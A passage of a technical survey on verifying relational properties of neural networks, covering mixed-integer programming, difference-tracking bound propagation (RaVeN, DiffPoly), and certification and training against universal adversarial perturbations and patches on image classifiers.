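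More than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving with adversarial disturbances was consistent with the result. With disturbances of up to 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14. At 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### Partial integer programming

Exact MILP still struggles with a few hundred neurons, even for local robustness. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran it for up to 10,000 seconds per image on a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs. It proved local robustness for 40% of the images. Another 10% were misclassified or successfully attacked, and the remaining half were undecided.

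Their own method is a partial MILP, which uses binary variables for a few ReLUs and relaxes the others. It computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, much as Wang and colleagues do when they encode selected ReLUs exactly. Both methods build on Chao Huang and colleagues' 2020 algorithm for single executions.

The method's main improvement is how it selects the exact ReLUs. The gap that Wang and colleagues use as a score measures how wrong a relaxation could be, but not whether the error affects the bound in question. Liao and colleagues first solve one fully relaxed program and use its solution to score the ReLUs. Suppose this program maximises a target neuron, and its solution gives an earlier ReLU the input 0 and the output 0.5. The real output would be 0, so the relaxation adds 0.5. If this ReLU feeds directly into the target with weight 2, its score is 2 · 0.5 = 1. If the weight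 is −2, the solution gives the ReLU the smallest possible output, which is already the exact value. The score is then 0, and a binary variable would not improve the bound.

Liao and colleagues prove that the score is at least as large as the improvement from making that one ReLU exact. In one test, 4 binary variables chosen this way gave the same accuracy as 24 chosen by the 2020 rule. For the network with 500 ReLUs, most of the programs need between 6 and 48 binary variables.

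In the combined method, α,β-CROWN first deals with the easy images within 10 to 30 seconds, and the partial MILP then handles the rest. On six difficult networks, the combination left 8 to 15% of the images undecided, compared with 20 to 58% for α,β-CROWN alone with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The combination took an average of between 46 and 417 seconds per image. The largest of these networks had 16,634 ReLUs.

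All of these results are for local robustness. Liao and colleagues leave global robustness to future work and expect it to be hard, because almost all ReLUs are unstable when inputs range over the whole domain. A few dozen binary variables would then cover a much smaller share of the unstable neurons, and encoding two copies of the network would double the number of those neurons. It is therefore unknown how much the better selection rule would improve the results of Wang and colleagues.

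### Other uses of integer programming for relational properties

Difference variables can also help identify neurons that can be encoded without binary variables. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares a network with a "hyper-network", whose weights are intervals and which therefore represents many slightly different networks at once. The requirement covers every input with coordinates between 0 and 1. Bound propagation first computes an interval for the difference between each pair of matching neurons. If the interval is small, the program describes the hyper-network's neuron with linear constraints, without binary variables. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) also uses MILP, but combines it with a search for violating inputs.

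LipMIP, a 2020 method described in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), is also exact but needs only one copy of the network. It uses integer programming to find a ReLU network's smallest Lipschitz constant K, which is the network's largest slope and gives the bound K·ε. In the two-layer example, the steepest part of the network is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so K = 2. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2, which is the exact answer.

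For larger distances, K·ε can be too high, because a network may be steep only over a short stretch. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) has K = 1 on the range from −1 to 1, so the bound for inputs 1 apart is 1. But its values all lie between 0 and 0.5, so the true difference is at most 0.5. Finding K is also NP-hard, and according to the review, even approximating it is hard under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

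*SMiLE* (2025) uses a MILP solver to build monotonicity, fairness and global robustness into a network's training, instead of checking for them afterwards. One experiment trained 15 models to recognise the digit zero, each with a different combination of input distance and permitted change in the score. Such a guarantee can be used to defend against attacks. If no permitted disturbance can change the score by more than 1, the system can reject every image whose score is within 1 of the decision threshold. No disturbance can then turn an accepted answer into the opposite accepted answer, and the check takes the same short time for every image.

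Two global robustness tools from 2026 avoid binary variables. Fukuda and colleagues relax both copies and their differences in one linear program, which they tested on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. For images, their domain is a small box around one known image, in which each pixel can vary by at most 12/256 in either direction. The tool by Athavale and colleagues covers larger domains. It tracks the difference between the copies through every layer and solves linear programs only for the outputs. On an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, it proved in 182 seconds that changing an input by at most 0.001 cannot change its class if the network classifies it with more than 99% confidence. With a 70% threshold, the proof took almost two hours.

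## Propagating bounds on differences through every layer

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues solves several optimisation problems for every neuron. Tracking the differences between executions by bound propagation takes less computation. Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, built RaVeN, a tool that propagates bounds on these differences from layer to layer and then solves a single MILP for the whole verification problem. RaVeN handles any number of executions, so it can also check whether one perturbation makes a network misclassify several images.

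### Comparing two similar networks

Difference tracking began with the comparison of two networks. Engineers often compress a network by rounding its weights, and Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) developed *ReluDiff* to prove that the original and compressed networks give nearly equal outputs for the same input. Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting the ranges is too imprecise for this, just as it is for two copies of one network.

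Paulsen and colleagues instead track the difference at every pair of matching neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs y in the first network and y′ = y + Δy in the second, and its connection to the next layer has weight w in the first and w′ in the second. This connection contributes the difference

w′y′ − wy = w′·Δy + (w′ − w)·y.

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. If the networks are identical, the second term is zero and every difference stays zero. ReluDiff therefore needed less than a second to prove that a network gives the same outputs as itself. The verifier ReluVal, which received both copies as one large network, timed out after several hours. Of the 842 properties, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413. Later that year, *NeuroDiff* (2020) introduced linear bounds on the difference between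 two ReLU outputs.

RaVeN applies the same idea to one network with several inputs. The weights are then equal, so all differences come from the inputs.

### What DiffPoly stores

The part of RaVeN that propagates the bounds is called DiffPoly. As before, let z and z′ be the weighted sums that a neuron receives in two executions, y and y′ its outputs after the ReLU, Δz = z′ − z and Δy = y′ − y. For each of z, z′ and Δz, DiffPoly stores

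- two numbers, a lower and an upper bound;
- two linear formulas, again a lower and an upper bound, in the values and differences of earlier neurons.

It stores the same for y, y′ and Δy. Researchers in program analysis call a fixed format for bounds like this an abstract domain.

RaVeN bounds each execution separately with an existing verifier. DiffPoly computes the bounds on the differences between executions. It allows only one lower and one upper formula per quantity, because more would make the calculations too slow for large networks.

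### Weighted sums and ReLUs

Weighted sums need no approximation. As in the interleaved encoding, the constants cancel, so Δz is the same weighted sum of the previous layer's differences. This formula serves as both the lower and the upper bound.

For a ReLU, DiffPoly first looks at the possible signs of z and z′:

| z | z′ | Δy |
|---|---|---|
| never positive | never positive | 0 |
| never negative | never negative | Δz |
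| never positive | never negative | z′ |
| unstable | never positive | −ReLU(z) |
| unstable | never negative | z′ − ReLU(z) |
| unstable | unstable | ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z) |

Swapping the two executions gives the three remaining combinations. The first three rows are exact linear formulas. In the others, DiffPoly replaces each remaining ReLU with straight lines. Take the fifth row and suppose that z lies between l and u. The upper edge of the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), and one of its lower edges gives ReLU(z) ≥ z. Subtracting both from z′ produces

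z′ − u·(z − l)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ z′ − z.

If −l is larger than u, DiffPoly uses the other lower edge, ReLU(z) ≥ 0, and the upper bound becomes z′.

These rules give loose bounds when both neurons are unstable, because they relax each ReLU separately. DiffPoly therefore has a second set of rules, which depend only on the sign of Δz. Because a ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, 0 ≤ Δy ≤ Δz if Δz is never negative, and Δz ≤ Δy ≤ 0 if Δz is never positive. If Δz can have either sign, DiffPoly uses the same bounds as the interleaved encoding.

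Often a rule from each set applies. DiffPoly then calculates the number that each formula gives and keeps the formula with the tighter number.

For a smooth activation function, the mean value theorem implies that the ratio Δy/Δz equals the function's slope at some point between z and z′. The slope of the sigmoid lies between 0.105 and 0.25 for inputs from −2 to 2. If z and z′ are both in [−2, 2] and Δz = 0.1, then Δy lies between 0.0105 and 0.025.

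### Substituting back to the inputs

To turn a formula for Δz into a number, one can insert the known ranges of the previous layer's differences. This is fast but loses information. Consider a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₂, z₃ = y₁ − y₂.

Suppose the second execution raises each input by between 0 and 0.1. Both ReLUs receive only non-negative inputs, so Δy₁ = Δz₁, which lies between 0 and 0.2, and Δy₂ = Δz₂, which lies between 0 and 0.1. Δz₃ therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.2.

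Back-substitution inserts formulas instead of ranges until only the inputs remain:

Δz₃ = Δy₁ − Δy₂ = Δz₁ − Δz₂ = (Δx₁ + Δx₂) − Δx₂ = Δx₁.

Now Δx₂ cancels, and Δz₃ lies between 0 and 0.1, which is exact.

When ReLUs are unstable, the formulas are only bounds. To get an upper bound, DiffPoly then substitutes upper formulas where the coefficient is positive and lower formulas where it is negative. Each substitution may remove one error and add another, so DiffPoly computes a numerical bound after every step and keeps the tightest.

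### Two inputs and one perturbation

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate RaVeN with a network that has two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = −2x₁ + x₂.

The score of class 1 is s = y₁ − y₂, and the score of class 2 is −s. Input A = (11, 14) belongs to class 2 and input B = (14, 11) to class 1. An attacker adds the same perturbation to both inputs and may change each coordinate by up to 6.

An attacker who could perturb each input separately would succeed. Adding (6, −6) to A gives (17, 8), for which s = 9 and the network chooses class 1. Adding (−6, 6) to B gives (8, 17), for which s = −1 and the network chooses class 2. We still need to determine whether one perturbation can cause both errors.

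Let the unprimed values belong to A and the primed ones to B. Whatever the perturbation is, it cancels when one input is subtracted from the other, so Δx₁ = 3 and Δx₂ = −3. DiffPoly passes these differences through the network:

| Difference | From separate ranges for A and B | From DiffPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Δz₁ = Δx₁ − Δx₂ | −18 to 30 | 6 |
| Δz₂ = −2Δx₁ + Δx₂ | −45 to 27 | −9 |
| Δy₁ | −9 to 15 | 0 to 6 |
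| Δy₂ | −10 to 1 | −9 to 0 |
| Δs = Δy₁ − Δy₂ | −10 to 25 | 0 to 15 |

The perturbation can cause an error on A only if it makes s positive, and on B only if it makes s′ negative. If it did both, Δs = s′ − s would be negative, but the last row shows that Δs is at least 0. Therefore, no single perturbation can cause errors on both inputs.

### Adding the bounds to a mixed-integer program

Real questions about universal perturbations involve more inputs and classes, and a single bound on a difference is rarely enough to answer them. RaVeN therefore gives all its bounds to a MILP solver. The MILP contains the exact relation between the inputs and, for every layer, the bounds on each execution's values and on the differences between executions. It also includes the valid formulas that DiffPoly had to discard.

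The program relaxes all ReLUs and uses integer variables only at the output, to record which inputs the network classifies correctly. For k inputs and m classes, it needs k(m + 1) integer variables. Five images and ten classes need 55, regardless of the network's size, whereas an exact encoding needs one for every unstable neuron in every execution. The solver looks for the perturbation that leaves the fewest inputs correctly classified. Because of the relaxation, the result can be lower than the network's true worst-case accuracy but never higher.

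For the two-neuron example, the solver can minimise the larger of the two margins by which the network classifies A and B correctly. A minimum of at least 0 proves that no perturbation fools it on both. Banerjee and colleagues compare three sets of constraints:

| Constraints | Minimum |
|---|---|
| One linear relation between inputs and outputs per execution, with the inputs of A and B linked | −5.306 |
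| Triangle relaxations in every layer, with the inputs of A and B linked | −1.564 |
| The same, with DiffPoly's bounds on differences | 0 |

The first row represents a 2023 method by Yi Zeng and colleagues. In the second row, the solver reaches −1.564 using a pair of executions that cannot occur together. The first hidden neuron receives −7.16 for A and −1.16 for B, but its relaxed outputs are 2.94 for A and 0 for B. A real ReLU never gives a smaller output for a larger input. DiffPoly's constraint Δy₁ ≥ 0 excludes this pair, and the proof succeeds.

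### More than two executions

With k executions, RaVeN runs DiffPoly on each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which means 10 pairs for 5 executions and 1,225 for 50. In the worst case, the running time of this step grows as k²n³ for a network with n neurons, and the number of constraints in the MILP grows as k²n. The pairs are independent, so RaVeN could process them in parallel, but the published version handles them one at a time.

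Comparing only neighbouring executions would take less computation but be less precise. Suppose an unstable neuron receives z in executions 1 and 3 and z + 1 in execution 2. Its output can rise by up to 1 from execution 1 to 2 and fall by up to 1 from execution 2 to 3. Adding these bounds shows only that the outputs of executions 1 and 3 differ by at most 1, whereas comparing the two executions directly shows that their outputs are equal.

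### Results on universal perturbations

Banerjee and colleagues tested RaVeN on eight convolutional image classifiers with 60,000 to 2.5 million parameters. Four classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and four classify small colour photographs from CIFAR10. For each test, they drew five random images and computed the accuracy the network is guaranteed to keep under the worst shared perturbation. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results.

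RaVeN guaranteed a higher accuracy than both the method of Zeng and colleagues and a simpler one that verifies each image separately, on all the CIFAR10 networks and at every perturbation size. The results for MNIST were similar. On the smallest MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, RaVeN added 25 percentage points to the guaranteed accuracy. The method of Zeng and colleagues, which links the executions only at the inputs, was hardly better than separate verification on CIFAR10.

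In another test, the attacker tried to push every image into the same chosen class. For one such class, RaVeN guaranteed an accuracy of 70% on a CIFAR10 network, compared with 33% for each of the other two methods.

RaVeN achieves these gains but runs more slowly than separate verification. On the smallest MNIST network, it took 2 seconds per batch of five images, compared with 0.04 seconds for separate verification. On the two largest CIFAR10 networks, it took about 200 seconds, compared with 16 and 36 seconds. The MILP solver used most of this time.

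More powerful one-execution verifiers did not close the gap. The next table compares RaVeN with two of them, MNBaB and α,β-CROWN, which both use branch and bound. The second task uses strings of 20 images, each showing a 0 or a 1. A single perturbation changes all 20 images, and the verifier bounds how many the network can misclassify.

| Task | RaVeN | MNBaB | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR10, changes up to 8/255 | 37% | 25% | 16% |
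| Average time | 8 s | 23 s | 40 s |
| Most misread digits out of 20, changes up to 0.25 | 10 | 18 | 18.5 |
| Average time | 5 s | 209 s | 186 s |

The results in this comparison differ partly because MNBaB and α,β-CROWN allow a different perturbation for each image, which makes the attacker stronger. In the two-neuron example, separate perturbations fool the network on both inputs, so even a perfect one-execution verifier could guarantee only 0% accuracy, while RaVeN guarantees 50%.

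### How much the differences contribute

RaVeN combines a layer-by-layer relaxation of all executions with bounds on their differences. When Banerjee and colleagues removed the difference constraints, the guaranteed accuracy on the CIFAR10 network in the table fell from 37% to 15%. This is below the results of both branch-and-bound tools, so RaVeN's whole advantage over them on this network comes from the difference constraints.

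For the digit strings and a network with sigmoid activations, RaVeN without difference constraints was no better than separate verification. Adding the constraints raised the average time from 0.5 to 1.4 seconds, and from 3.9 to 8.4 seconds on the CIFAR10 network. Much of the increase came from running DiffPoly. On one MNIST network, the extra constraints reduced the time to solve the MILP from 4.7 to 4.1 seconds.

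### Results on monotonicity

Monotonicity involves only two executions, and DiffPoly can prove it without a MILP. If the chosen feature is larger in the second execution and the lower bound on the output difference is at least 0, the output cannot fall. Banerjee and colleagues also split the feature's range and checked each part separately, which tightens the bounds.

One experiment compared RaVeN with Pasado, a tool that bounds a network's derivatives, on a network with tanh activations trained on census data. It checked five features over ranges of different sizes. For small ranges, Pasado proved 94% of cases and RaVeN 92%. When the feature could vary by up to 4 in either direction, Pasado proved 2% and RaVeN 66%. Pasado took 37 seconds on average and RaVeN 4 seconds. DiffPoly alone took less than a second and proved about as much as Pasado.

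On a small ReLU network that predicts house prices, an older method designed for such networks proved monotonicity for all 98 test inputs. DiffPoly proved 95 or 96, depending on the range, but took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.25.

### When tracking differences gains little

Difference tracking doesn't help if an attacker can perturb each input independently and the property being verified concerns each execution separately. Even if the inputs share a perturbation, it may help little when the original inputs are far apart.

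The reason can be seen in the first hidden layer, where a shared perturbation leaves Δz fixed. Suppose z is unstable, with bounds l and u, while z′ = z + Δz is never negative. Since y′ = z′, the constraint Δy ≤ Δz reduces to y ≥ z, which is already an edge of the triangle. The constraint Δy ≥ 0 reduces to y ≤ z + Δz, which the triangle also implies because its upper edge lies below the line z + Δz at both ends of the range. The triangle likewise implies the difference constraints if z′ is never positive. So in this layer, the difference constraints improve on the triangles only at neurons that are unstable in both executions.

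At such a neuron, the ranges of z and z′ both contain 0. They also have the same width, because the same set of perturbations produces them, so z and z′ must differ by less than this width. In the two-neuron example, the ranges are 24 and 36 wide, and the differences are only 6 and 9. If two images differ by much more than the perturbation can change them, usually few neurons meet this condition. Banerjee and colleagues chose their images at random and did not measure how the gain depends on the distance between two images.

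Tracking differences also helps little when perturbations are very small, because most neurons are then stable and verifiers that analyze one execution at a time are already precise. For the digit strings with sigmoid activations, α,β-CROWN gave better bounds than RaVeN at the smallest perturbation sizes. On MNIST, RaVeN's relative advantage grew with perturbation size.

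## Proving that no single perturbation fools many inputs

RaVeN's main experiments concerned universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that such changes exist for the leading image classifiers of the time and are barely visible. In their definition, a perturbation is universal if it is small and adding it changes the classifier's answer for most natural images.

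Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. If an image x keeps its class after v is added, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes x + v into another class and adds this change to v. If v has become too large, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation of the permitted size. It repeats the process until v fools enough of the images.

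Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 new ones. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, and no pixel could change by more than 10. For six networks, the perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the answers. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 also fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the images. Retraining a network on perturbed images helped only a little, since a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76% of the images, down from 94%.

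### A weaker attacker

A universal attack adds the same perturbation to every image. An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each image could also use the same one every time, so universal attacks never cause more errors than the best per-image attacks. Experiments also suggest that universal attacks are easier to defend against. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) found in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, works better against universal perturbations than against perturbations made for single images. The universal perturbations that still fooled their networks were clearly visible.

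Universal attacks are easier to carry out than attacks tailored to each image, because the attacker doesn't need to see the image or compute anything for it. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, argue that this makes universal attacks the more realistic threat in many situations.

To measure robustness against such an attacker, take k images x₁, …, xₖ whose correct classes are known. For a perturbation δ, let C(δ) be the number of images xᵢ for which the network classifies xᵢ + δ correctly. The quantity to certify is

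the minimum of C(δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

*Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, calls this the k-UAP (universal adversarial perturbation) problem.

### An example with two margins

The margin of an image is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network classifies the image correctly if the margin is positive. Suppose that δ is a single number between −1 and 1 and that two images have the margins

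m₁ = 0.5 + δ and m₂ = 0.5 − δ.

The attacker can cause an error on the first image with δ = −1 and on the second with δ = 1. A verifier that examines each image separately can therefore certify neither image, so it guarantees 0 correct answers out of 2. But an error on the first image requires δ ≤ −0.5, and an error on the second requires δ ≥ 0.5. No single δ satisfies both conditions, so the network always classifies at least one image correctly.

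This proof tolerates some imprecision. If the verifier's lower bounds on the margins are too low by g, they are 0.5 − g + δ and 0.5 − g − δ. Their sum is 1 − 2g, so for g < 0.5 at least one of them is always positive and the proof still works. For g ≥ 0.5, both bounds are zero or negative at δ = 0, so the verifier cannot certify even the unperturbed images.

### One shared perturbation in a mixed-integer program

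Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, turned this idea into the first certification method for universal perturbations. For each image i and each wrong class j, bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the correct class's lead over class j:

lead of the correct class over j ≥ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ for all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here aᵢⱼ contains one coefficient per pixel. The image itself is a constant, so δ is the only variable on the right-hand side.

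A verifier for single images would now insert the worst δ for each bound, which gives bᵢⱼ − ε·‖aᵢⱼ‖₁, where ‖aᵢⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This lets every image have its own perturbation. Zeng and colleagues instead keep δ as a variable and put the bounds for all n images into one MILP. Their constraints are somewhat longer, but the following version has the same minimum:

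minimise q₁ + … + qₙ

subject to

- aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ ≤ τ·(qᵢ + 1 − sᵢⱼ) for every image i and wrong class j;
- for each image i, exactly one of the variables sᵢⱼ is 1;
- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and all qᵢ and sᵢⱼ are 0 or 1.

The constant τ is at least as large as any value the bounds can take. The solver uses sᵢⱼ to choose one wrong class for each image. If qᵢ = 0, the bound for the chosen class must be zero or negative, so it no longer rules out an error on image i. If qᵢ = 1, the constraints for image i have no effect. The sum of the qᵢ therefore counts the images that remain provably correct, and the zeros count the possible errors.

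In the two-margin example, q₁ = q₂ = 0 would require both δ ≤ −0.5 and δ ≥ 0.5, which is impossible, so the minimum is 1. If we add a third image with margin 0.8 − δ, setting δ = 1 causes errors on the second and third images. The minimum is still 1, now out of three images.

As in RaVeN's program, the number of binary variables depends only on how many images and classes there are.

### How much sharing the perturbation helps

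Zeng and colleagues compared their method with separate verification on random samples of 100 images. These are some of the certified accuracies:

| Network | Training | ε | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | ordinary | 8/255 | 52% | 63% |
| MNIST, four layers | ordinary | 8/255 | 41% | 52% |
| MNIST, four layers | adversarial | 32/255 | 54% | 67% |
| MNIST, large | ordinary | 6/255 | 7% | 9% |
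| CIFAR10, ResNet-2B | adversarial | 3/255 | 29% | 33% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-4B | adversarial | 1/255 | 51% | 55% |

The gain is largest when the bounds are neither very tight nor very loose. For the large MNIST network at 8/255 and for ResNet-4B at 3/255, both methods certified 0%. Sharing δ cannot help if the bounds are already negative at δ = 0. To gain more, Banerjee and Singh tighten the linear bounds of several executions together.

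A network can have a low certified accuracy even when attacks on it fail. Three universal attacks with changes of up to 16/255 lowered the accuracy of one ordinarily trained network from 99% by at most 0.4 percentage points, yet its certified accuracy was 0.3%. (Zeng and colleagues list the dataset as CIFAR10, but an accuracy of 99% suggests handwritten digits.) A network of the same design, trained to have tight interval bounds, had a certified accuracy of 96%.

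### From a sample to new images

A certificate for n images gives no guarantee for the next image. Zeng and colleagues therefore prove a statistical theorem. Let U(δ) be the probability that the network classifies a random new image correctly after δ is added. Let R be the certified accuracy on n images drawn independently from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

U(δ) ≥ R − t for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

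where t is the solution of

(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ).

The number ξ is the accepted risk that the sample is misleading. For 90% confidence, ξ is 0.1.

The theorem covers infinitely many perturbations, but its proof needs to consider only one. Let δ* be the perturbation that is worst for the whole distribution. It does not depend on the sample, so whether the bounds certify each sampled image under δ* is a series of independent yes-or-no results, like tosses of a biased coin. The proof then has three steps:

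1. R is a minimum over all perturbations, so it is at most the share of sampled images certified under δ*.
2. By Bennett's inequality, a standard result about averages, this share exceeds its expected value by more than t with probability at most ξ.
3. The expected value is at most U(δ*), because the network classifies every certified image correctly.

Together, these steps give R ≤ U(δ*) + t, and U(δ*) is the lowest value of U.

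A more precise version of the theorem adds the gap in step 3 to the guarantee. This gap measures how loose the linear bounds are under δ*. It is usually unknown, but it is never negative, so the guarantee still holds without it.

Solving the equation shows how many percentage points the theorem subtracts from the certified accuracy:

| Images in the sample | 90% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
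| 5 | 62 | 94 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

For large samples, halving the loss takes about four times as many images. A single batch of five images is almost useless for guaranteeing accuracy on new images. For the four-layer MNIST network with ordinary training and ε = 6/255, a sample of 1,000 images guaranteed an accuracy of 84.73% on new images with 90% confidence, so the certified accuracy on the sample must have been about 88.2%. Larger samples also tend to raise R, since one perturbation has to fool more images.

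Using Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than Bennett's, would make the theorem slightly stronger by allowing t = √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)) in the same proof. For 100 images and 90% confidence, this subtracts 10.7 points instead of 11.5.

### Training networks for certified universal robustness

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including guaranteed output bounds in the training loss. Before 2024, such methods trained networks to resist a separate attack on each image. They minimised

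the average over images x of the largest loss that any perturbation v can cause on x + v.

Against universal perturbations, it is enough to minimise

the largest value, over perturbations u, of the average loss on the images x + u.

The second quantity is never larger than the first. Xu and Singh's CITRUS method uses this difference to avoid training against perturbations that fool only one image.

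For each batch, CITRUS first runs an ordinary attack on every image xⱼ to find an adversarial perturbation vⱼ. It then adds each perturbation to the other images in the batch. The loss for image xᵢ is

the sum over all j ≠ i of L(xᵢ + vⱼ, τ),

where L(x, τ) is computed from interval bounds on the network's scores for all inputs within distance τ of x. Let l be the lower bound on the correct class's score and uₘ the upper bound on the score of a wrong class m. Then

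L = ln(1 + the sum of e^(uₘ − l) over all wrong classes m).

This loss is small if the correct class is guaranteed to win by a wide margin.

The sum leaves out xᵢ's own perturbation vᵢ. A perturbation that fools the network only on xᵢ is not universal, and one that also fools it on xⱼ may already be in the region around vⱼ. In a test on CIFAR10, including vᵢ reduced the accuracy on unperturbed images from 63% to 50% and hardly changed the certified accuracy.

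The regions around the vⱼ do not cover every possible perturbation, so the guarantees come from running a verifier on the trained network. Xu and Singh computed the certified accuracy for sets of five images and averaged it over the test set. This average is also a valid lower bound on accuracy when the whole test set shares one perturbation, but it may be too low because it allows a different perturbation for each set.

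The next table compares CITRUS with the best result from three methods that train against separate attacks. Standard accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images. TinyImageNet contains small photographs from 200 classes.

| Dataset and ε | Standard: CITRUS | Standard: best other | Certified: CITRUS | Certified: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
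| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 79.8% | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 63.1% | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.6% | 29.0% | 26.3% | 24.7% |

CITRUS mainly improves standard accuracy, by up to 10.3 percentage points. Certified accuracy rose in three cases and fell in two, never by more than 1.7 points. CITRUS takes longer per batch as batches grow, because the number of image-perturbation pairs grows with the square of the batch size.

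By contrast, the best method for adversarial training against universal perturbations reached 95% standard accuracy but only 1.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255. Anyone who needs a proof at this perturbation size thus gives up about a third of the standard accuracy.

CITRUS's main network has seven layers, and the images are small. The 2016 attacks used larger networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Zeng and colleagues describe certification at that scale as an open problem.

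### Patches

The certificates above cover only perturbations that change each pixel by a limited amount. A patch, such as a sticker, changes only a small part of the image but can change that part completely. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives only trivial guarantees when changes are very large or unlimited.

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, study patches that an attacker places at the same position in every image. They want to prove that no patch of a given size makes the network choose a given target class on at least a share θ of all images. They examine only random sets of K images, whereas asking for a patch that works on every possible image leads to a harder class of problems, as Wurm later proved.

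For each patch position and each of the K images, bound propagation produces a condition that the patch's pixels must satisfy to force the target class. A solver then checks whether one patch can satisfy all K conditions. If no patch can do so at any position, the set of images is safe.

A patch that fools a share θ of all images fools all K randomly chosen images with probability θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 0.59. If such a patch exists, at most 41% of five-image sets can be safe, meaning that no single patch fools all five images. Showing that more than 41% of all such sets are safe therefore rules the patch out. With K = 1, a patch that fools the single image often exists, so the set is often unsafe. With K = 50, more than 99% of sets would have to be safe, and each check would take longer.

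Pham and Sun tested a digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. For target class 0, their statistical test needed 95 sets to accept the hypothesis that no such patch exists. This is the smallest number their settings allow, so the verifier must have proved all 95 sets safe. The other classes needed up to 188. The guarantee is statistical, as in the theorem by Zeng and colleagues. In other experiments, Pham and Sun found patches with a fairly high success rate for some networks that nobody had tampered with.

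More recent work on patches often certifies one image at a time. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the image into groups of pixels and let the attacker change any k groups. If δ_g is the change to group g, its length ‖δ_g‖₂ can be at most ε. Trying every combination of groups would take too long, so they replace the choice with a single constraint:

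the sum of ‖δ_g‖₂ over all groups ≤ k·ε.

Every permitted attack satisfies this constraint, so the relaxation is sound. The relaxation also allows changes spread thinly over many groups, which makes it slightly imprecise. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, the method certified 91% of the images, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. These certificates also hold if the attacker must use the same patch on every image, but a method that exploited this restriction might certify more.

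Other defences run the classifier on several copies of an image, each with a different region masked. If one mask covers the whole patch, the patch cannot affect the classifier's answer for that copy. *CertMask* (2025), which is intended for high-resolution images, constructs a set of masks guaranteed to cover every possible patch position. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees that the system will detect every harmful patched version of a certified image. Masking avoids bounding individual neurons, but the guarantee applies only to the classifier together with its masks.

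## Tightening bounds jointly over several executions

The method of Zeng and colleagues computes a linear bound for each image before it links the images. A joint proof can fail as a result, because a network has many valid linear bounds, and the best one for a single image is not always the best one for a group. In 2024, Banerjee and Singh built RACoon, a verifier that chooses the bounds for several images together.

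As in ordinary bound propagation, α·z is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z) at an unstable ReLU for every slope α between 0 and 1, and each choice of slopes gives a different linear bound on the network's output. Tools such as α-CROWN tune the slopes for one execution at a time, to get the best guarantee against the worst perturbation of that execution.

### A linear program for two images

Suppose an attacker adds the same perturbation δ to two images, and each coordinate of δ lies between −ε and ε. To keep the example simple, let there be only two classes, so that each image has one wrong class. Bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on each margin:

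m₁ ≥ c₁ + L₁·δ and m₂ ≥ c₂ + L₂·δ.

Here c₁ and c₂ are the bounds for the unperturbed images, and L₁ and L₂ contain one coefficient per pixel. The network classifies at least one image correctly if, for every δ, the larger of the two bounds is positive. RACoon's linear program finds the smallest value that the larger bound can take:

minimise t subject to c₁ + L₁·δ ≤ t, c₂ + L₂·δ ≤ t and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

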